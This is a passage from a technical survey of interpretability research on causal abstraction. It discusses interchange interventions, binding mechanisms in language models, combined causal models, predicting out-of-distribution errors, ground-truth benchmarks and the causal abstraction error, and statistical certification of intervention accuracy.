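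The researchers chose pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Suppose the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last word of the prompt from the source into the base. The positional mechanism then predicts "jam", because Ann is in the second group of the source and jam is in the second group of the base. The lexical mechanism predicts "ale", Ann's partner in the base. The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", the answer in the source. If copying the activations has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

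In Gemma-2 2B, with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the swap pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The other two mechanisms mattered most in the middle. The reflexive one contributed most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical one when the answer came last.

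An answer of "pie" could also mean that the swap had copied the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the base. If the site holds the answer itself, the model should return "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to point to in the base. The model did not return "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, but it did after a swap one layer later, so the usual layer probably holds a pointer.

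#### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a high-level model with all three variables. After a swap, let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The model gives the answer in group i the score

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i;\,i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}(i_L)\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}(i_R)\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

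The first term is a bell curve centred on the position, and its width σ depends on that position's place in the list. Each of the other terms adds to the score of a single group. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of swaps in Gemma-2 2B. They then compared the predicted probabilities with the network's on held-out combinations of positions, using a similarity score on which 1 means the two distributions are identical.

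| High-level model | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical one | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive one | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

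The older explanation, in the fifth row, does worse on average than treating every group as equally likely, because it gives all the probability to one group. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76 without adding a variable. The older explanation therefore did badly partly because it left out two mechanisms and partly because it described the variable it kept as more precise than it is.

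These scores compare probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the high-level model correctly predicts 95% of individual answers. The fitted model has 44 adjustable numbers, since the lexical and reflexive weights can differ at each of the 20 positions, but it had to fit thousands of combinations. The general pattern also appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks.

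They also put filler sentences between the groups. The pattern changed little at first, but as the text grew longer, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, the positional information for the first half of the list had nearly disappeared, except for the first group. The three variables may still be the right ones for long texts, but weights fitted to short texts would give wrong predictions.

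### The objection that success defines the groups

Li and colleagues applied their method to a similar task with ten groups, using a high-level model with only the positional variable. Among 512 prompts that Gemma-2 2B answered correctly, only 24% of the pairs were joined. The prompts on which the explanation worked were mostly questions about the first three positions and the last one, while the rest were mostly about the six positions in between. This is the same weakness that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by comparing positions directly.

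One objection is that the reasoning is circular, because if we group inputs by whether their swaps succeed, the IIA within the successful group is bound to be high. A researcher could take any bad explanation, discard the inputs on which it fails, and report a near-perfect score for the rest.

Chance is unlikely to explain this group. If the 24% of pairs that are joined were scattered at random among 512 prompts, the largest group with every pair joined would have only seven or eight members. If each position were equally common, about 200 of the prompts would ask about the four edge positions.

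The classifier is a better reply because it assigns an input to a group before anyone tries a swap on it. A classifier that used only the position in the question put the first three positions and the last one in the good group. On the inputs in that group, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs passed in both directions. With sparse autoencoder features, these figures rose to 98% and 97%. We can therefore predict where the explanation will work, at least for new prompts of the same kind.

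The position rule scores lower but is more useful, because people can read it and see why it might hold. A classifier with hundreds of features may predict success without making clear what the high-level model lacks. Neither classifier shows that the boundary would stay in the same place with 20 groups or with filler text, and the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it would move.

#### Cities and their languages

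A classifier can also learn to recognise a group of no interest. Li and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark to look for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a version of DAS to change the language and preserve attributes such as the continent, but the IIA on new data was only 14.3%. Their method then found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy.

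Li and colleagues conclude that the directions found by DAS separate a few large languages but don't represent language in general. The scores within the groups are weak evidence even for this. If we swap the language of London into a prompt about Sydney, the high-level model predicts "English", which the network would have answered anyway. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 100% in a group of English-speaking cities. Even if the chosen directions carried no information about language, the search would still find one group per language, starting with the most common. That would produce the order they report, with English separating first and Spanish second, if these are the most common languages in the data.

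The positional result does not have this problem. If the four positions at the edges are equally common, only a quarter of the pairs in that group have questions about the same position, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%, not 90% or 98%. Reporting this baseline for every group would be an easy way to distinguish the two cases.

### Different high-level models for different inputs

After dividing the inputs into groups, the researcher still has to decide how to change the explanation. In the logic task, the groups differed in a variable that the high-level model lacked, "A and B". Adding it lets a single model cover all inputs. In the list task, the groups differed in the position in the question, which the high-level model already contained. The boundary between those groups was where one mechanism became unreliable and the network relied on others instead.

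*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes keeping several simple high-level models and using each only for the inputs it suits. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. DAS could find each number separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In the layers between, no high-level model with a variable for the sum of two of the numbers fitted well. The model with x + y fitted better than those with the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads x and y before z. The researchers suspected that the network was at different stages of the calculation on different inputs.

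A combined model divides the inputs into sets and assigns a high-level model to each. For example, it might use x + y as its inner variable when x is at most 3, and y + z when x is between 4 and 6. Inputs that fit none of the proposed models go to a trivial model, whose only inner variable is the total. The trivial model almost never fails a test because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model.

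To choose the sets, they use a graph like the one Li and colleagues later adopted, but give a pair half a point if the swap succeeds in only one direction. For each candidate model, they rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed, then add them to a set one by one until another input would bring the set's IIA below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest set to its model and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

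Requiring a higher IIA reduces the number of inputs a researcher can explain. In the addition task, combined models were stronger than single ones at thresholds of 90% and above. The researchers also tested expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which gave 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, each single model covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

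Some of this gain is automatic, since a search over more models can usually match more inputs to a model. A fairer comparison would also combine models whose variables the network surely doesn't use and measure how much coverage they add.

Combining models also leaves out some tests, because the search scores each model only on swaps within its own set of inputs. If 48 of the 64 inputs fall into two equal sets, half of the possible swaps among them have a base in one set and a source in the other. The search doesn't use these swaps to choose the sets, although they could show whether the network works in two different ways.

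The researchers also divide the inputs into sets using the results of the swaps, not a rule such as "x is at most 3". This is good enough when they can test all 64 or 1,000 inputs. For a language model, they would need something like Li and colleagues' classifier to decide which high-level model applies to a new sentence.

### Predicting mistakes on new kinds of input

All these methods look for the inputs on which an explanation holds. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a variable found on familiar inputs can predict when the network will make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. If the network usually gets the right answer by computing a certain variable, an answer it reaches without computing that variable is more likely to be wrong.

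They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used DAS to find its variable in the network. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's activations from the new input into several familiar inputs that the network answers correctly, then checks how often the outputs change as the high-level model predicts. If they usually do, the network has probably computed the variable normally, and the method predicts that it will answer the new input correctly.

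One task is to decide whether a price lies within a given range, and the new inputs use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. In indirect object identification, the new inputs use names from another language. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the researchers added distracting text. The table compares the method with the network's own confidence and with a probe trained to separate correct from wrong answers. Each number is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The number before the arrow is for familiar inputs, and the one after it is for new inputs.

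| Method | Prices | Names | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.810 → 0.770 |
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.694 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

The probe did best on familiar prices, but once the currency changed it did no better than the network's confidence. Counterfactual simulation's performance fell much less. It performed best in eight of ten such changes across the five tasks, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no advantage on familiar MMLU questions, perhaps because the high-level model captured their multiple-choice format but nothing about law or algebra. A method that needs less computation, which trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence,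 did worse in most tests.

These results are good evidence that variables found by intervention can be useful beyond the inputs used to find them. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be. It also doesn't show that the high-level model holds on the new inputs. The method predicts a mistake when a new input doesn't produce the variable in the usual way, so the explanation serves partly as a description of normal operation that helps detect faults. The new inputs also kept the task the same and changed only its presentation, such as the language or wording.

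Huang and colleagues also suggest that, when two sites have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts whether the network answers correctly. On familiar inputs, sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as the IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes on new inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the network computes the variables at those sites easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

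This rule is sensible for monitoring a network but less clearly right for describing its algorithm, because an early variable can be a real step in the calculation even if errors never occur at that step.

### What a claim must state to generalise

We can't infer from success on ten chosen changes which further changes are safe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that to work out which are, researchers must first say exactly what they claim. In their view, researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, and the other explanations that the evidence can't rule out. To apply the claim to new inputs, researchers also need to give the conditions under which the causal effect would carry over.

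They distinguish three kinds of claim, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, we know they contain information about it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, we know this intervention works on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that we have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the intervention will work on a new kind of attack. The third kind of claim is about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it obeyed.

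Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this third kind largely unverifiable without further supervision or assumptions. This seems too pessimistic about interventions on specific activations, since we can rerun the network on the same prompt and change only those activations. Their view is more plausible for high-level variables, because to find out what would have happened if the model had "recognised the danger", we first have to decide which activations count as recognising it.

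For example, the short-list evidence for how models handle lists came from swaps at particular sites in prompts with two or three groups. On such prompts, an exact position and a slightly blurred one can give nearly the same predictions, so the evidence does not rule out either. Extending the claim to 20 groups requires assuming that the model locates a group equally precisely in a longer list. Anyone who had stated this assumption could have tested it on longer lists. Felekis and colleagues similarly require an abstraction to hold over a stated set of environments.

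In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to be stronger than the evidence. Typically, a paper called its result "the" circuit for a behaviour, or used a verb such as "encodes" for something a probe had found. Such words may just be conventions of the field, as Joshi and colleagues caution, so the figure doesn't measure how often the researchers were wrong.

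Some researchers prefer a more practical standard. They choose a measurable task that resembles the real goal and keep whichever methods succeed at it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the substitute task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. The probe for prices, for example, was the best of the three methods until the currency sign changed.

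Huang and colleagues had to run the test to find out whether their variables would still work when the currency changed, because stating the assumptions would not have been enough. Joshi and colleagues expect their framework to show which changes are likely to make an explanation fail, but they have not yet tested this by predicting such failures in advance.

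## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

Nobody has a list of the variables a trained language model uses, so when an explanation passes one test and fails another, as the carry variable in Llama did, researchers can't look up which result was right. To check a test, they need a system whose correct explanation they already know. The test should accept that explanation and reject deliberately broken versions of it.

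### Networks with built-in algorithms

The first such networks came from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns short programs directly into the weights of a transformer. Each variable of the program gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. Steps that involve one position in the text become blocks of neurons, and steps that collect information from other positions become attention heads. The program that Miller and colleagues studied, which computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x", becomes a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions encode the input, one records whether the current character is "x", and one holds the answer.

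Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and variables that never overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They started from an existing method that penalises a network whenever its output after a swap differs from the high-level model's prediction. This method never intervenes on parts of the network that have no counterpart in the high-level model, so those parts can affect the output unnoticed. For example, two unmatched units might both hold x and enter the output with opposite signs. Their contributions cancel in ordinary runs, but swapping only one unit changes the output.

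Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped an unmatched part. Parts outside the circuit often affected the output without this penalty. Once the penalty was added, swapping them had little effect, but setting them to zero still changed the output. This may be because an unmatched part can supply a constant that the rest of the network needs, which swapping preserves but zeroing removes.

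These networks let the researchers grade methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods. But each network performs only one small task, so a method that succeeds on these networks could still fail on a language model. Researchers continue to use networks with built-in algorithms. For example, Sun and Toneva compiled their sorting and counting programs, then converted the results into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks.

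### Ten systems and more than thirty measures

The broadest comparison so far goes beyond neural networks. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) chose ten systems with an accepted high-level explanation. For each, they wrote the map between the system and its explanation by hand and prepared several broken versions of the system, the explanation or the map. The table gives one example of each.

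| System | Low-level model | Correct high-level model | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Give temperature the wrong exponent |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Make prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 moving particles | Heat equation | Set the rate of diffusion to zero |
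| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Multiply the rate of diffusion by ten |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Double the force between spins |
| Compiled transformer | Network states | Program that ranks three numbers | Reverse the ranking |
| Gene network | Gene levels in six cells | A signal switches on a gene in neighbouring cells | Map the gene to cells that are not neighbours |
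| Logic circuit | Single wires | Addition of two-bit numbers | Invert the inner carry and correct for it later |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates | Replace "exactly one" with "at least one" |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | Fix one bit of a register at 0 |

Méloux and colleagues then tried more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Some compare only outputs, some compare how outputs respond to input changes, some assess the information carried by internal states, and the rest compare the two levels under interventions. They rescaled the measures to run from 0 to 1 and wanted an error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

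Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones, and they could be applied to every system. Several other measures, including some based on information theory, assigned high errors even to correct explanations. The comparison was less fair to Sobol indices, which measure how much each input contributes to variation in the output. Méloux and colleagues note that they used too few samples for these indices on several systems.

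A simulated gas is a useful test of the measure that Méloux and colleagues propose because physicists know that the ideal gas law works when particles are far apart and fails when they are crowded together. The measure gave the law an error of about 0.02 at a density of 0.05 (in the simulation's units) and close to 1 above 0.45. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, had an error below 0.05 over a wider range of densities. The measure therefore recovered the known limits of both explanations, though each score came from only ten samples.

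### The causal abstraction error

Their measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average disagreement between the two routes in the definition of causal abstraction:

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\mathrm{state}(H_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{state}(N_i))\big)\Big]$$

As before, τ translates the low-level state and ω translates the intervention, but i is now random. D measures the distance between the two results on the high-level variables the researcher chooses to score. An error of 0 means the two results always agree on those variables.

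CAE differs from IIA in three ways. It can compare inner variables as well as outputs. It often sets several variables at once, so it can find errors in how they combine. It sets variables to values chosen in advance, whereas IIA copies whatever value occurs on a source input. CAE therefore requires the researcher to specify which low-level states stand for each value of each variable.

The procedure's most distinctive step is testing the dropped variables. In some trials, it replaces them with random values or adds random noise to them. The high-level model has no counterpart for this disturbance, so it predicts no change. If the output does change, the error goes up. Causal scrubbing also replaces dropped variables, but with values from other inputs, so it can't produce a value that never occurs in an ordinary run.

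### Six hidden faults

Méloux and colleagues built six small examples in which a wrong explanation matches the system's ordinary behaviour. The last three columns show whether each measure could distinguish the wrong explanation from a correct one over 100 runs.

| Fault | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without the dropped-variable test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A dropped resource changes the number of prey | No | No | Yes |
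| XOR leak | Two dropped variables can switch the output on | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong inner value | The explanation has m = 3x instead of 2x and corrects for it later | No | Yes | Yes |
| False intermediate step | The explanation has m causing y, but only x does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreachable state | The explanation is wrong only about a value that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing link | The explanation has x causing y directly, but it does so through m | No | Yes | Yes |

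In the XOR leak, the high-level model is a chain in which M copies the input X and the output Y copies M. The low-level model has two further variables, a and b, and computes

$$y=m\ \text{or}\ (a\ \text{xor}\ b)$$

The part in brackets is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. In ordinary runs both are 0, so y equals m. Interchange interventions on M always give the predicted output, because a and b stay at 0. Copying a and b from another input also changes nothing, since they are 0 there. The circuit without a and b is perfectly faithful under any ablation that sets both to 0.

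Suppose we set m to 0 and give a and b random values. Half the time they differ, and the output becomes 1 although the explanation predicts 0. When m is 1, the output is 1 whatever a and b are. So if m is 0 half the time, the explanation fails in a quarter of the trials that disturb a and b. We have to vary a and b independently, because setting both to 1 would leave the output unchanged.

Whether this fault matters depends on what the explanation is for. If no input makes a and b differ, the chain correctly describes every ordinary run. But it is wrong about some interventions, and would be wrong about a new kind of input that changed only a or only b.

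#### What counts as a miss

In the example with the wrong inner value, IIA fails to detect a wrong choice of units, which matters only if the researcher has a reason to fix the units beforehand. The system computes m = 2x and returns m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and returns (2/3)m + 3. If the source has x = 3, a swap sets m to 6 in the system and to 9 in the explanation, and both return 9. CAE sets m to 6 in both, so the system returns 9 and the explanation returns 7. The explanation would be correct if its variable were defined as 1.5 times the system's.

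Two other results are surprising. IIA detected the unreachable state, even though a swap can't produce that state if source values come only from ordinary inputs. It also failed to detect the missing link, where swapping m changes the system's output but the explanation predicts no change. The IIA used in these experiments may have chosen its source states or scored its outputs in an unusual way. The usual version would still detect two of the six faults, but it would detect the missing link instead of the unreachable state.

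#### Which parts to disturb

The dropped-variable test is useful only if the researcher disturbs the right parts. Some dropped parts, like the second hidden layer of the hand-built network for comparing pairs, pass on what the retained variables determine. Disturbing that layer would change the output and make a good explanation look bad. Méloux and colleagues avoid this by declaring such parts "internal" and not disturbing them. But the researcher decides which parts are internal, so the test could miss a leak through a part wrongly declared internal.

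The disturbance can also be too strong. In the example with the unreachable state, it sometimes pushed the low-level model into conditions that don't normally occur, which raised the error of the correct explanation as well. The full measure then needed more trials than the version without the disturbance. Language models are likely to have this problem too, since enough noise in almost any part of one would probably change its output.

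Most of the ten larger systems have no dropped variables to disturb, so the two versions of CAE are the same for them. One appendix lists the logic circuit and the gene network as the only exceptions, but according to another, the logic circuit has no such variables either. The evidence for disturbing dropped variables therefore comes mainly from two of the six small examples. They show clearly what goes wrong without this step, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

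### How many tests it takes to find a fault

Suppose an explanation fails on a share p of the possible tests, and we draw tests at random. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, we need

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If half of all trials disturb the dropped variables in the XOR leak, the probability p that a trial exposes the leak is 1/8, and 23 trials are enough. Detecting a fault that appears in 1% of trials takes about 300 trials, and detecting one that appears in 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

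Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their broken explanation gives the first number the highest rank when it should have the lowest. This error occurs with probability 1/ℓ in a list of length ℓ with no repeats. They calculated that 95% detection would take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements for lists of 2 to 15 numbers followed this line closely. Our formula gives slightly more for long lists (44 interventions at length 15, compared with about 38), but also grows almost linearly.

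They conclude that the effort required depends on how rare the fault is, not on the depth or width of the network. This is encouraging for large models only if the faults are common. A language model accepts far more kinds of input than a ranking program does, so an important fault could be extremely rare in a random sample.

The researchers also found that about 30 interventions were enough to tell broken explanations from correct ones in most systems. By the same calculation, 30 tests have a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if it affects at least 9.5% of tests. Many of the benchmark's faults, such as a reversed ranking, are much more common than that. The gas needed more interventions because its measurements were noisier. The researchers judged whether a fault was detected by comparing repeated scores for a broken explanation with repeated scores for a correct one. This comparison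 is not possible for a language model, because nobody has a correct explanation of one.

### Stopping early and choosing the tests

The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, but people often watch the score and stop when it seems good enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method for putting reliable error margins on such evaluations. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and which score to average.

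An ordinary 95% confidence interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at one planned sample size. If we check after every test, we get many chances to be misled. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, in which there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals, at every sample size, contain the true average. The researcher can then stop at any point. The simplest version allows the interval after n tests an error probability of

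$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These probabilities add up to δ, which is 0.05 here. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 9.5 percentage points on either side, compared with 4.3 for a similar interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It works as if each candidate value of the true average had its own gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the method rules out any value whose gambler reaches that amount. In Asiaee's experiments, this version reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

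One experiment used a digit-recognition network with half the units in one layer pruned. When each test swapped about a tenth of the remaining units, the best pruned network had an IIA of 99%. The betting method certified that its IIA was at least 90% after 64 tests, while the simpler method needed 1,141. The betting method needed 64 tests even for an unpruned copy of the network. If we had fixed the number of tests beforehand, 29 without a failure would have been enough. When each test swapped about half of the units, the same pruned network had an IIA of only 69%, so we can't infer much about harsher interventions from a certificate for milder ones.

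#### Looking for failures on purpose

Researchers may also want to test more often where they expect failures. Take again an explanation that fails only on one kind of sentence, which makes up 2% of the target population. If half the tests are drawn from that population and half use only the suspect sentences, 51% of tests will fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the intervention's frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the sample. Each failure then has a weight of 0.02/0.51, which brings the weighted average back to 2%. The guarantee still holds if the researcher chooses tests based on earlier results, as long as each test is chosen before its own result is known.

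Targeted testing did not make certification faster. In one comparison, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests to certify an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at least 90%. Sampling with a fixed preference for influential units took 1,708, and sampling with a preference updated from earlier failures took 3,800. The updated method came closer to random sampling when the goal was to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, needing a median of 118 tests compared with 88. Failures were common in that experiment, so random tests found them quickly. Targeted testing should help more when failures are rare, but these comparisons did not cover that case.

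Choosing the best of many explanations needs a further correction, because one of them may score well by luck. If we try 100 candidates, we can allow each an error probability of 0.05% instead of 5%. If we fix the number of tests in advance and see no failures, ruling out a failure rate of p or higher then takes about 7.6/p tests instead of 3/p, which is often feasible.

### What a low error leaves undecided

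Asiaee says that a certificate applies to a score and doesn't show that the explanation is right. For example, he tested circuits in GPT-2 on indirect object identification by measuring how much of the normal preference for the correct name returned when he restored a circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and one of only three heads recovered 96.4%. The betting method certified that both recovered at least 90%, after 102 and 110 tests respectively. These certificates don't show which circuit is the right explanation, and more tests of the same kind would only measure the two scores more precisely.

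CAE also evaluates a high-level model and a map that someone has already chosen. Méloux and colleagues accept that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, as it can with IIA when alignment maps are unrestricted. They guard against this partly with constructive abstraction's rule that groups of variables must not overlap. But if researchers may rotate or otherwise transform a layer first, they must again decide which transformations to allow.

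The benchmark offers little evidence on that decision. Its maps are often trivial. For example, the gas simulation already outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and all three descriptions of the processor use the same registers. The only neural network among the ten systems is the compiled transformer, and its map covers only the input numbers and the final ranks. The high-level model has no variable between them, so the test can't show whether CAE would identify the right one.

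The networks that Gupta and colleagues trained have known inner variables, but each variable corresponds to whole attention heads or blocks of neurons. Testing a method such as DAS would require networks whose known variables lie along directions within a layer, which Gupta and colleagues suggest training in future work.
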